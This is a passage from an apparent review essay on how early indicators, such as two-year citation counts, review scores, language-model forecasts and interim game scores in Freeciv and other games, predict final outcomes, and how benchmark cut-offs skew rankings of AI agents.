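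Wang found even lower correlations among highly cited papers and for counts adjusted for field. This is unsurprising, because looking only at highly cited papers tends to lower the correlation, and pooling unadjusted counts from different fields can inflate it. A committee comparing strong papers within one field should therefore expect a lower correlation than the one for all papers together.

More recent work has mostly added other signals to the early citation count. *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact using early citations* (2025) combines citation windows of zero to six years with readership on Mendeley, a program in which researchers save papers they want to read or cite. Early citations and readership were the most important predictors. Open access and funding were also associated with higher impact at first, but their effect diminished over time, so part of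 an early lead can come from easier access to the paper. *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows* summarises the usual advice, which is to wait at least three to five years before judging a single paper. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* finds that the choice of window matters relatively little for research groups and universities.

### Two windows that overlap

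*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) ranked 126 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, by their citations over 12 months and over 17 months. The two rankings correlated at ρ = 0.992. Out of context, this looks like strong evidence that one year is enough to judge an AI paper.

But the 17-month count includes the first 12 months. If citations arrived at a steady rate and by luck alone, the ordinary correlation would be √(12/17) = 0.84 and ρ would be about 0.83. The observed value is higher, so the papers that led after a year mostly kept their places for another five months. This does not show that they will keep them for ten years. Important papers that attract readers slowly would look the same as unimportant ones in both windows.

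Huang and Zhou use the comparison only to show that their results do not depend on which of the two windows they choose, and it is sufficient for that purpose.

### A model of a paper's citation history

The best-known attempt to forecast a single paper's citations combines three assumptions. Citations attract further citations, interest fades with age, and some papers appeal to other researchers more than others do. Dashun Wang, Chaoming Song and Albert-László Barabási (2013) turned these into a formula in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*. In their model, a paper that has c citations at age t gains new ones at the rate

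dc/dt = λ(c + m) f(t).

Here m is a constant, roughly the number of references in a typical paper, which they set at 30. It allows a paper with no citations to receive its first. The function f(t) describes how interest rises and then fades, and it has the shape of a bell curve when time is on a logarithmic scale. Solving the equation gives the paper's citations at any age:

c(t) = m × [exp(λ × Φ((ln t - μ)/σ)) - 1].

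Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It climbs from 0 to 1 as the paper ages, and can be read as the share of the paper's lifetime of attention that has already passed. Each paper has three parameters of its own:

- λ, the fitness, is its appeal relative to other papers.
- μ, the immediacy, sets how soon attention comes. Half of it has passed at age e^μ.
- σ, the longevity, sets how widely the attention spreads over time.

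Once Φ reaches 1, a paper's total number of citations is m × (e^λ - 1). This total depends only on the paper's fitness, λ, so two papers with the same fitness end with the same number of citations, however quickly those citations arrive.

A paper's fitness, λ, is hard to estimate while the paper is young. The table follows two invented papers with σ = 1. One has a fitness of 1 and has received half of its attention by age two. The other has a fitness of 2 but takes almost four years to receive half of its own.

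| Age | Fast paper | Slow paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 6 |
| 2 years | 19 | 19 |
| 5 years | 38 | 69 |
| Eventually | 52 | 192 |

After two years the papers have the same number of citations, and a forecaster could tell them apart only by the slightly different way those citations built up. A few chance citations in the first year would hide that difference, so the forecaster could easily mistake an ordinary paper that gathers citations quickly for an excellent one that gathers them slowly.

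In 2014, Jian Wang, who wrote the study of citation windows, published a challenge to the model with Yajun Mei and Diana Hicks. They repeated the analysis and found that for about 15% of papers, the fitted values of μ and λ were unreasonably large, which led to enormous forecasting errors. By their figures, the model did worse than using a paper's short-term citation count as the estimate of its long-term count. The model's developers replied that this was overfitting, meaning that the parameters had been fitted to chance details in a short record. They argued that standard methods for keeping parameters within a plausible range would prevent it, and that the model beat the short-term count with or without those methods.

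Those methods pull each paper's estimate towards what is usual for papers. This makes wild forecasts rarer, but a forecast for a two-year-old paper then relies heavily on the assumption that the paper is typical. The formula is more convincing as a description of complete citation histories than as a way to spot exceptional papers early.

### Papers that early counts miss

Some of the errors have a pattern. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured delayed recognition across 22 million papers from more than a century. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and add up how far the paper fell below that line along the way:

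B = Σ [c₀ + (c_max - c₀) × t/t_max - c_t] / max(1, c_t),

where c_t is the number of citations in year t, c₀ the number in the first year, and c_max the peak, which the paper reaches in year t_max. The sum runs from year 0 to the peak. A paper whose citations climb steadily to the peak has a B of zero. A paper with no citations for ten years and 20 in the next has a B of 90.

They found no natural boundary between "sleeping beauties" and other papers, and concluded that delayed recognition was not exceptional. An older study by Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs seems to contradict this. According to Abramo and colleagues, it found that papers from 1980 with few or no citations in their first three to five years almost never became highly cited within 21 years.

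Both can be right, because they describe different things. The older study measures how often a neglected paper becomes a great success, which rarely happens. Ke and colleagues measure every degree of delay, over a longer period, and include papers that other disciplines took up long after their own had lost interest. Neglected papers usually stay little cited, but the exceptions include some important work, such as the 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, whose citations took off only in the 1990s.

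A more predictable error is that early citations tend to underrate novel papers. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017), in *Bias Against Novelty in Science*, looked at research articles from 2001 and treated an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together. About 11% of articles did this. The most novel ones, which made more combinations or more distant ones, were more likely than ordinary articles to be among the top 1% by citations in the long run, but less likely to be among the most cited over a short window. They also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected, so a committee that looked at the journal instead of the citation count would make the same mistake.

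This is worse than random error for a funder who wants original research, because the early count is too low for the papers the funder is looking for. Peer review may not correct it. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) cites research in which reviewers also marked down novel work.

*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) cites a finding that papers by small research teams also wait much longer for citations than those by large teams. It focuses on the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the sources it built on. Short citation windows underestimate the long-term disruptiveness of small teams' work. The index can take more than ten years to settle, but the evidence for that figure is thin. *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows* points out that the study behind it examined only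 four papers.

### Expert judgement, prizes and replication

Mixing fields sometimes lowers correlations to the 0.1 to 0.5 found in the British comparison with expert scores. *The influence of time and discipline on the magnitude of correlations* (2015) gives an example with four humanities articles and four life-science articles. Within each group, citations rank the articles in exactly the order of their quality, so the correlation (ρ) is 1. If every life-science article has more citations than every humanities article, ρ for all eight is only 0.488. Mixing papers that have had different amounts of time to collect citations also lowers the correlation. But the British study adjusted for both field and year, so these effects cannot explain much of its result.

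Prizes are hard to test citations against because so few papers win them that nearly all are tied. Single cases show that citations and prizes can diverge. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, presents most accepted papers as posters and gives a few of them a talk as well. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) tracked 1,527 papers submitted to ICML in 2023. The most cited, with 979 citations in 16 months, got only a poster.

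Citations predict replication worse than they predict any other outcome. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) compared papers from leading journals in psychology, economics and general science whose findings other researchers had tried to reproduce. Papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded, and the gap did not close after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations to a failed finding acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. If so, the pattern may be limited to selective journals, where an unexciting paper needs solid evidence to be accepted, but committees pay the most attention to those journals.

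### Review scores and authors' own rankings

A paper's reviewers and authors can assess it before it has any citations. In Huang and Zhou's data, the average review score correlated at 0.57 with citations after 17 months. The correlation was 0.43 among accepted papers and 0.41 among rejected ones.

These figures are probably higher than a conference would see. Huang and Zhou chose papers spread evenly across the range of review scores, while most real submissions are close to the borderline, where scores separate them less clearly. All 126 papers also had at least one citation. Huang and Zhou cite an earlier analysis of ICLR 2020, in which correlations with the citation rate were only 0.17 within accepted posters and 0.22 within rejected or withdrawn papers.

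Disagreement between reviewers limits any such correlation. For ICLR 2025, Huang and Zhou estimate that only a third of the variation in single reviewers' scores reflects differences between papers. Averaging scores from about four reviewers raises the share to two thirds. Su and colleagues note that when the conference NeurIPS had papers reviewed twice in 2021, the second set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

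As an alternative, Su and colleagues asked authors who had submitted several papers to ICML 2023 to rank them, and 1,342 did. An author who ranks papers cannot claim that all of them are outstanding. The table compares average citations over 16 months for authors' highest and lowest papers, first by the author's own ranking and then by the final review score.

| | Accepted, highest | Accepted, lowest | Rejected, highest | Rejected, lowest |
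|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Review score | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do. For accepted papers, this conclusion depends largely on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first but reviewers scored lower than the authors' other submissions. The comparison covers 280 authors, so that paper shifts a group's average by about 3.5 citations. Without it, the gap in average citations between the higher and lower groups would fall from 13.5 to about 10 for the authors' rankings and rise from 7.9 to about 11.4 for the review scores. Measures less sensitive to one extreme paper show no difference between authors and reviewers. By either method, a quarter of the higher group had more than about 21 citations, and a quarter of the lower group had more than about 15.

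The advantage among rejected papers is better supported. The corresponding figures are 8 and 5 citations for the authors' rankings, and 7 and 6 for the review scores. Authors may know something about their rejected papers that reviewers missed. They may also promote their favorite papers more, which would make their ranking partly a cause of the citations. Su and colleagues found that the results held after accounting for self-citations and preprint dates, but the effects of talks and publicity are harder to rule out.

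Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one author, and 14 had the highest initial review score among an author's papers. The difference of three papers is only weak evidence that authors' rankings identify highly cited papers better than review scores do.

No study here compares reviews, authors' rankings and early citations on the same papers over a long period. The figures suggest that reviews and authors' rankings are most useful in the first year, when most papers have few or no citations, and that after two or three years a paper's citations so far are the better predictor of its later citations.

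### A committee with two years of data

Papers that are exactly two years old fall between the ages of the Italian papers at the end of 2002 and at the end of 2003, so their ρ with the eight-year ranking should fall between the values in those two columns, about 0.8 to 0.9 in oncology and 0.6 to 0.8 in applied mathematics. In the faster fields, a hiring committee can be fairly confident that a two-year-old paper in the top fifth will not end up among the least cited, but it cannot tell the best paper from the third best.

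The committee's task is usually harder than this because its shortlist is preselected, which lowers the correlation, and because the candidates' papers differ in age. A six-month difference matters a great deal when the older paper has been out for only two years. Comparing each paper with others from the same field and the same months removes the age problem. Averaging over several papers by one candidate also helps, unless the papers are slow to gather citations for the same reason. For example, a candidate who works in a small team on an unusual combination of subjects will look weak on every paper.

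A grant committee has a further reason for caution, because it is choosing future work and early citation counts are least reliable for original work. It would make sense to treat a high two-year count as evidence that other researchers are using the work, and a low count as hardly any evidence against the work, particularly in mathematics, the social sciences and psychology. Candidates can name their best papers, and committee members can read them. Reading is the only one of these methods that could reveal whether the results are sound.

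### Forecasts by language models

Language models could in principle forecast a paper's citations on the day it appears. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this. The benchmark gives a model the titles, abstracts and authors of four papers from the same 2025 conference on language technology, along with papers from 2021 to 2024 and their citation counts as of October 2025. The model has no internet access, so it cannot look up the answer. It must pick the paper that will have the most citations, rank all four, or place each in one of four citation ranges (0-10, 10-50, 50-200, and over 200).

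An answer counts only if it is exactly right, so an order with two neighbouring papers swapped scores nothing. These scores are not comparable with a rank correlation, which would give credit for a nearly correct order. A model that guesses at random will pick the leading paper one time in four and get the whole order right one time in 24.

Citations are one of four subjects in the benchmark, which has over 30,000 questions. Another is whether a paper will win a conference award. Some award questions concern older papers, because a model that does much better on those may be reproducing the result from its training data. Ye and colleagues also compare models that answer at once with agents that can run programs on the supplied records for up to 15, 30 or 50 steps. More steps generally helped the agents. Having tools helped a lot on tasks where the agent had to search through evidence, but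 little or inconsistently on more structured predictions. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and later ones may do better.

The outcome in the citation task is itself an early signal, because the papers were at most about a year old when the answers became available. Even a model that predicted those answers perfectly would only have substituted for a one-year citation count. In the Italian data, the ranking at the end of the publication year correlated at 0.24 to 0.60 with the ranking seven years later.

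Huang and Zhou tested five ways of having GPT-4o-mini judge papers from their abstracts. When it rated each paper separately, its ratings had a correlation of 0.24 with citations after 17 months. The correlation was 0.38 when it rated papers in groups of five, and 0.57 for human reviewers. Four of the five methods could tell likely acceptances from likely rejections, but their ratings had almost no relation to citations among accepted papers. Group rating still had a correlation of 0.33 among those papers. It also kept most of its correlation after Huang and Zhou adjusted for the human scores, so it may pick up something that reviewers miss. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

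Fine distinctions are also difficult in biomedicine. In *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models against expert recommendations from H1 Connect, a service on which experts recommend articles. The models were right over 80% of the time when distinguishing articles with at least three recommendations from articles with none. They were right less than half of the time when judging whether an expert had rated an article good, very good or excellent, where guessing would be right about a third of the time. Their judgements correlated positively but moderately with citation indicators.

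### Simulated research communities

Researchers can rerun a simulation to see how a paper would have fared with a different start, which they cannot do with historical records. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, gave AI agents the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025 and asked which they would read in full. In some communities, each agent could see how many earlier agents had chosen each paper.

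In one experiment, Chupilkin credited randomly selected papers with five choices before the first agent arrived. Agents then chose these papers 60% of the time, compared with 14% for the others. Because the head start was random, merit cannot explain the difference. An evaluator who saw only the counts would have found that early popularity predicted later popularity very well.

When no paper had an artificial start, quality, as the model judged it, still mattered. The overall rankings of papers in communities with and without visible counts had a correlation of 0.95. Visible counts mainly concentrated attention on fewer papers, but they also made chance leads last longer. With visible counts, a paper that was ten percentage points ahead of its usual popularity among the first ten agents stayed 3.1 points ahead among the next 90, compared with 0.2 points without them. All the agents were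 copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and they read only abstracts, so the size of the effect may be quite different among scientists who know their field. The result still supports one assumption of the citation model, that a lead can sustain itself.

*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates research communities over ten years. Its 61 simulated worlds contain over 40,000 researchers, each controlled by a language model. Every year the researchers choose a topic, submit papers, review each other's submissions, apply for grants and decide what to do with rejected work. Those who run out of money leave. To submit a paper, a researcher picks a real one that fits its topic and presents it as its own. It can cite only work that would have been available by that year.

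Several early signs in these worlds were misleading. Researchers who moved into distant topics were at first more likely than others to remain active, but by year ten 41% of them were still active, compared with about 53% of those who stayed closer to their expertise. In worlds made up of university researchers, allowing more submissions per project raised the number of accepted papers by 63% to 69%, which an evaluator who looked only at published output would have judged a success. But when the number of grants stayed fixed, the share of the original researchers still active in year ten fell from 39% to 24%.

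Narrowly winning an early grant, however, gave no detectable advantage over the next three years. Like the others, this result depends on the rules of the simulation. Language models select the papers cited in it, and a model may recognise a famous paper from its training data, so a paper's simulated success could partly reflect its real success.

*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) simulates laboratories, with tasks built from real research records such as open notebooks and raw instrument data. Agents can take more than 100 kinds of action across the laboratories. In most tasks, an agent must decide which of a laboratory's conclusions hold and how to test them. In others, it must find the cause of a failed experiment or work out a procedure. The tasks cover the experiments but not how other scientists receive the results.

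None of these three simulations has an agent run a laboratory, see its citation count as it grows, and receive a grade based on that count years later. A benchmark that did this could start many runs from the same position and report ρ at every checkpoint, which would separate good decisions from lucky starts far better than data on real careers can. But its citations would have to come from simulated readers. If those readers followed visible counts as closely as Chupilkin's agents did, early citations would predict the final score well because the designers had built the readers that way, and the result would not apply to real papers.

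## Games replayed to the end

A researcher can save a computer game and play on from the same point many times, but cannot rerun a paper's history from its second year. Liu and colleagues used such replays to separate how good a position was from how lucky the player was afterwards, since the result of a single game depends on both.

### From a saved position to a final outcome

For the main Freeciv measurement, they took 40 games of 120 turns, each with four players, and followed one player in each game.

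1. They saved every game at five-turn intervals, from turn 10 to turn 115.
2. From each saved position, the game's built-in computer players played on to turn 120. They did this eight times, with different random events each time.
3. The average of the eight final scores became the outcome of that position.
4. They then paired positions from different games, no more than ten turns apart. A pair is reversed if the position with the higher current score has the lower average final score.

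In the random walk described earlier, the halfway leader ends up behind in 25% of pairs. Replaying each run many times from the halfway point would average out the later luck, and the leader would stay ahead in every pair. Because the Freeciv scores are averaged over replays in this way, most reversed pairs there are not just bad luck. Something in the position that the current score leaves out affects the final score, and a correlation based on single games cannot show this.

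Some luck remains after eight replays, so Liu and colleagues count a pair of positions only if their two outcomes differ by more than twice their pooled error. For example, if the eight final scores from each position have a standard deviation of 6 points, each average has a standard error of 6/√8 = 2.1 points. The difference between two averages then has an error of √(2.1² + 2.1²) = 3 points, so the pair counts only if the averages are more than 6 points apart. Without this rule, chance would decide the order of two equally good positions, and half of these pairs would look reversed however well the current score predicted outcomes. Liu and colleagues dropped the pairs that failed this test and those with equal current scores, which left 57,846 of about 81,000 possible pairs in the Freeciv games.

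Some of the remaining reversals probably come from comparing different turns. About four in five of the possible pairs are five or ten turns apart, and scores grow during the game. If two players each gain a point per turn, a player with 45 points at turn 60 will finish with 105, while a player with 42 points at turn 50 will finish with 112 despite the lower interim score. Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing all runs at the same checkpoint.

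### Eight games

Liu and colleagues applied the same procedure to seven other games. They measured the current score in each one by a number that players can see during the game.

| Game | Current score | Who finishes the game | Replays per position | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | lead in distance left to travel | simple search, 10% random moves | 100 | 8% |
| Catan | public victory points | program that grabs points greedily | 48 | 14% |
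| Chess | value of the pieces | weakened chess engine | 20 | 16% |
| Hearts | penalty points so far | random play | 100 | 18% |
| Freeciv | in-game score | built-in players | 8 | 26% |
| 2048 | running score | one-move lookahead, 10% random moves | 100 | 31% |
| Go (9x9 board) | area held | simple search, 10% random moves | 100 | 39% |
| Othello | lead in discs | two-move search with some randomness | 24 | 68% |

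The rates are only roughly comparable, because more replays reduce the error, which lets closer pairs count. The error with 100 replays is about 3.5 times smaller than with eight. Even so, backgammon had the lowest rate. Its current score is the distance a player's pieces still have to travel, which is close to what decides the race.

In most of the games, the share of reversed pairs depends heavily on how far the game has progressed:

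| Game | First tenth | Third tenth | Fifth tenth | Seventh tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 10% | 6% | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| Catan | 25% | 15% | 12% | 11% | 12% |
| Chess | 6% | 21% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| Hearts | – | 20% | 22% | 12% | 4% |
| Freeciv | 55% | 40% | 29% | 24% | 8% |
| 2048 | 73% | 38% | 29% | 41% | 19% |
| Go (9x9 board) | 0% | 21% | 58% | 37% | 15% |
| Othello | 61% | 72% | 69% | 59% | 33% |

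Freeciv's steady fall comes largely from investment. Citizens add to a player's score, but founding a new city requires a Settlers unit, which uses up two citizens under the default rules. A player who expands early therefore falls behind one who lets the first city grow, but the new city later adds citizens of its own and helps with research and wonders. Near the end, new investments have no time to produce a gain, and most of what a player has already built will still count on the last turn. Language-model agents tend to neglect this kind of investment. In tests on a Civilization-style benchmark, *SAGA* (2026) found that city development was the first thing other agents sacrificed.

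The number of citizens that Settlers use up cannot be the whole explanation. Under Freeciv's older "classic" rules they use up only one, yet 27% of pairs were reversed, about the same as under the default rules. The rate in the first tenth was lower, at 41%, but it was 46% in the third tenth. The 55% figure for the default rules is also imprecise. The earliest saved positions are from turn 10, and the first tenth contains only those, one per game. With 40 games, 55% is hard to distinguish from chance.

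Go has a different problem. The simple count used here credits each player with their stones on the board and the empty points that only their stones surround. In the middle of the game, many doomed stones are still on the board and count for the player who is about to lose them. Large areas that one player is likely to win count for nobody until the border is closed. As players capture the doomed stones and close the borders, the count approaches the final result. The 0% in the first tenth may rest on as few as 30 pairs, the study's minimum for showing a figure.

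For most of a game of Othello, the player with fewer discs usually went on to get the better result. A player with many discs often has few good moves left and must give the opponent access to a corner, where discs can never be turned over. Elsewhere on the board, each move turns over opposing discs, and even late in the game a single move can turn over several lines at once.

### Who plays the rest of the game

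The final outcome of a position depends on who plays it out. In chess, a bishop and knight are worth more than a rook by the usual piece values. Against a lone king, a strong player wins with either, so neither position is better for that player. A weak player usually wins with the rook but often fails to force checkmate with the bishop and knight, so replays by weak players would rank the two positions in the opposite order from their piece values.

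All the players in the eight games are weak or scripted, and Liu and colleagues made several of them weak on purpose. The rates therefore show how often the current score wrongly predicts how such players will finish. Stronger players might turn some investments into a higher final score more reliably, which would make the current score a worse predictor, or they might recover from positions in which a weak player collapses.

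The same applies to a language-model agent in Freeciv. If the agent leaves a promising position that needs careful defence, the built-in players may hold it where the agent would have lost it. Liu and colleagues distinguish the position's value when the built-in players continue from its value when the agent continues. The second is usually more relevant for judging the agent.

Cost is still a reason to use scripted players. The 40 Freeciv games required 7,040 continuations, which together had about as many turns as 3,400 complete games. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports fees of $31 to $229 per game for a language-model agent playing Civilization VI, a commercial game of the same type. At those prices, 3,400 games would cost about $105,000 to $780,000.

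### Longer games

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues generated ten Freeciv games at each of three lengths. Every five turns, they correlated both the current score and the average of eight replays with the game's actual final score. The table gives the average correlations.

| Game length | Current score | Average of replays | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 turns | 0.81 | 0.98 | 30% |
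| 70 turns | 0.53 | 0.95 | 31% |
| 80 turns | 0.12 | 0.58 | 54% |

In the 70-turn games, the replays still predicted the result almost perfectly, while the current score had become a mediocre predictor. Most of what decided those games was already present in the positions, but the score did not reflect it. In the 80-turn games, the replays also did much worse, with a correlation with the result of only 0.10 to 0.39 early in the game. Either luck had more time to change the result or eight replays were too few to value an early position, so the score's flaws cannot explain all of the fall in its correlation to 0.12.

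The score did not get steadily worse as games got longer. In the 120-turn games, only 26% of pairs were reversed, fewer than at any of the three shorter lengths. The test is good evidence that a score can fail badly in a game of moderate length, but with only ten games per length, it is weak evidence that length is the reason.

### Two games from the same start

Pairs from different games differ in their maps and opponents as well as in how well they were played. To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues also compared games that their language-model agents had played during training. Some pairs began from the same save, with the same map and opponents, and others from different saves. The two games in a pair were compared at the same turn, and their final scores had to differ by at least six points because a game played only once has no error estimate.

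| Turns | Reversed, same start | 95% interval | Reversed, different starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 23.3% | 17.3–30.4% | 29.8% |
| 30–49 | 17.9% | 15.2–20.8% | 11.3% |
| 50–69 | 21.9% | 19.9–24.1% | 3.7% |
| 70–89 | 10.2% | 9.1–11.4% | 1.9% |
| 90–119 | 7.1% | 6.3–7.9% | 1.0% |

Many comparisons between games with different starts are easy, so an evaluator who looked only at those would think the score at turns 50 to 69 was almost always right. Some training games began from a position saved at turn 40, 80 or 100, so an agent could inherit a strong or poor civilization and keep that advantage or disadvantage to the end. The untrained agent, for example, finished with 40.7 points on average when it took over at turn 40, and with 7.4 when it played from the first turn.

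Evaluating decisions requires comparing games that began from the same start. In those comparisons, choosing by score gave the wrong game about one time in five until turn 70. When the starts differ, the error rate depends on how unequal they are. It was about 28% around the middle of the games between built-in players, which also began from different starts.

Even the same-start comparison does not completely isolate the effect of decisions. Each game was played only once from the checkpoint, so some of the reversals are luck. A cleaner test would start two agents from the same save, stop both at turn 50 and play each position out several times. Liu and colleagues' software can do this, but it would require many more games.

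### Judges of positions

Replaying takes time, so an evaluator might prefer a judge that reads two positions and immediately picks the better one. Liu and colleagues tested language models on 300 reversed pairs and 300 ordinary ones. The models read a text description of each position, with every player's score and the evaluated player's gold, technologies, cities and units. The researchers presented each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the position listed first.

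| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Reversed pairs | Reversed pairs, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.2% | 25.8% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 26.2% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.2% | 33.0% | 37.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.8% | 34.3% | 37.8% |
| Judge trained on final outcomes | 87.8% | 77.5% | – |

A coin toss would get half of the reversed pairs right. The frontier models got 26% to 34%, probably because they relied heavily on the current score, which by definition favors the wrong answer in every reversed pair. Telling them that this score can mislead raised their accuracy by only 3.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

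The models did not make up for this on the other pairs, because the current score ranks all of those correctly. If 26% of pairs are reversed, as in the 120-turn games, the frontier models would rank between 65% and 69% of all pairs correctly. Always choosing the higher current score, which requires no language model, would get 74% right, and the trained judge would get about 85%.

That judge is a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 10,800 pairs with known final outcomes. Before training, it ranked 26% of the reversed pairs correctly. To test whether the improvement came from the outcomes, Liu and colleagues trained two more judges on the same 3,592 pairs. The one trained on the replayed outcomes ranked 61% of reversed pairs correctly. The other, trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments, ranked 39% correctly, close to Sol's own score.

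The judge also needed information about the position beyond the scores. It ranked 69% of reversed pairs correctly when Liu and colleagues hid every score, but only 11% when it saw nothing but the scores. Some of what it had learned was specific to the default rules, and its accuracy fell to 59% on reversed pairs from games with the classic rules. GPT-6 Astra reached 49% on a smaller sample of those pairs, but the difference between it and the judge could be due to chance.

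Language models do not always follow the visible score. In Othello, GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 81% of reversed pairs but only 49% of ordinary ones, possibly because it applied too widely the idea that a disc lead is often a bad sign. GPT-5.4 mini showed the opposite pattern, with 19% on reversed pairs and 85% on ordinary ones. An evaluator who tested either model on only one kind of pair would badly misjudge it, so both figures need to be reported together.

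### A better judge with a worse ranking

The trained judge did less well in a more ordinary test. Liu and colleagues used it to rate positions from full games their own agents played during training, then compared the ratings with the games' final scores. The table gives Spearman's ρ for two training runs.

| Turns | Current score | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 0.34, 0.36 | 0.09, 0.10 |
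| 30–49 | 0.64, 0.65 | 0.42, 0.41 |
| 50–69 | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.60, 0.54 |
| 70–89 | 0.86, 0.87 | 0.64, 0.65 |
| 90–109 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.74, 0.76 |
| 110 to the end | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.77, 0.79 |

The plain score ranked positions better than the judge's ratings did in every period. This is compatible with the 77.5%, because that test used only reversed pairs, which the current score gets wrong by definition. In the agents' own games, most pairs were easy for the score, and the judge lost more accuracy by getting some of these wrong than it gained on the hard ones. The ratings were also fairly coarse, since the judge based each one on comparisons with only four other positions.

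Until late in the game, the judge's ratings predicted the final score better than the current score did. Between turns 10 and 29, their median error was 7.8 points in one training run and 9.6 in the other, compared with 15 and 16 for the current score. Early scores are far below final scores, while the judge's ratings are on the scale of final scores.

These rankings compare games from different starts, and the score has its biggest advantage in such comparisons. They do not measure which method better separates two decisions made from the same position, which may be why the judge still helped with training in the middle of the game. An evaluator choosing between the score and the judge for that purpose would need ρ within each start.

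### Civilization V and VI

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) predicted the winner at each turn of 551 games of Civilization V, in a different benchmark also called *CivBench*. In most of the games, language models set the strategy for several of the eight players while the game's own program moved the units. Chen and colleagues trained statistical models on finished games instead of replaying positions. These statistical models used up to 23 features of each player's position, such as technologies, cities and votes in the world congress, and were tested on games left out of the training.

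Prediction errors fell steadily as the games went on. Over all turns, the AUC, or the chance that a random reading from an eventual winner is higher than one from a loser, was 0.825 for the current score and 0.865 for the best model. This is a modest improvement for a model with so much more information.

A player can win Civilization V by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy, but the score predicted the winner reasonably well only when the win came by conquest. The average does not show this weakness, which resembles the one in Freeciv. Players who win in other ways often do not lead on score. In 146 of the 551 games (26.5%), the winner was not the player with the strongest estimated position over the whole game, even though that estimate gave later turns more weight. Chen and colleagues give the example of a surprise scientific victory.

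A developer who compared agents by the score would therefore favour those that play for conquest. The statistical models reduce this bias, but they learn from how these particular players finish their games. A position from which one of these players would win may be worth less to an agent that cannot exploit it.

The Civilization VI study by Andrews and colleagues shows how scores develop over a game. At turn 50, the average scores of three models were close, at 97 for Claude Opus 4.6, 112 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92 for GPT-5.4. By turn 150 they were 394, 416 and 320. Andrews and colleagues report that the runs that pulled ahead after turn 50 kept their leads to the end. The study does not measure how well the score at each turn predicts the result, and its 23 games, with three wins, would hardly be enough to do so.

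Those leads were little help in telling which model did best. Andrews and colleagues divided each agent's final score by the winner's, but the result did not reliably separate the models, partly because the opponents differed. A high score in a long game against a strong rival can be a smaller fraction of the winner's score than a low score in a short game against weak rivals. Of 13 measures they examined, how much of the map an agent had explored by turn 100 separated the models best, but with so few games and so many measures, that could easily be a coincidence.

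An agent can also check how close each rival is to winning, which is a more direct warning than the score. In all 20 defeats, this check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end, but in eight of them the agent did not check during the last 20 turns. An evaluator could record the same information at every checkpoint and test whether it predicts defeat better than the score does.

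## What a benchmark measures when it stops a run early

Most AI benchmarks set a limit and stop any run that reaches it. The score then depends on the agent's ability, its speed, and how much effort it puts into work that improves results only later.

### Five kinds of limit

A benchmark can limit clock time, steps, tokens, money or simulated days. (A step is usually one call to the model followed by one action, such as a command.) Each kind of limit rewards something besides ability.

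| Limit | What also raises the score |
|---|---|
| Clock time | fast servers and little reasoning before each action |
| Steps | packing more work into each step |
| Tokens | short reasoning and short records of earlier work |
| Money | a low price per token |
| Simulated days | early income instead of investment |

Consider a made-up example in which two agents work on a task worth 100 points. Each step takes the quick agent half a minute and costs 10 cents. It gains one point per step until it gets stuck at 60. Each step takes the careful agent two minutes and costs 50 cents. It spends its first ten steps writing tests, which earn no points, and then gains three points per step until it reaches 90.

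| Limit | Quick agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 | 15 |
| 90 minutes | 60 | 90 |
| 10 steps | 10 | 0 |
| 30 steps | 30 | 60 |
| $10 | 60 | 30 |
| $20 | 60 | 90 |

The careful agent overtakes the quick one after 60 minutes, 15 steps or $15, depending on how the budget is measured. So on the same task, an evaluator who allows 30 minutes will rank the quick agent higher, while one who allows 30 steps will rank the careful agent higher.

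The careful agent's 15 points after 30 minutes are also hard to interpret. On servers twice as fast, it would have had 60 points by then. On the original servers, it would also have had 15 if it had skipped the tests and gained one point per step from the start. The score at the cut-off does not show whether an agent is slow, weak or still doing work meant to raise its score later.

### From 90 minutes to three hours

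*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 90 minutes for each of 46 command-line tasks, such as repairing a program that analyses climate data or playing chess against a very strong engine. Each run earns a reward between 0 and 1 for the parts of the task it completes, and passes if the reward is at least 0.95.
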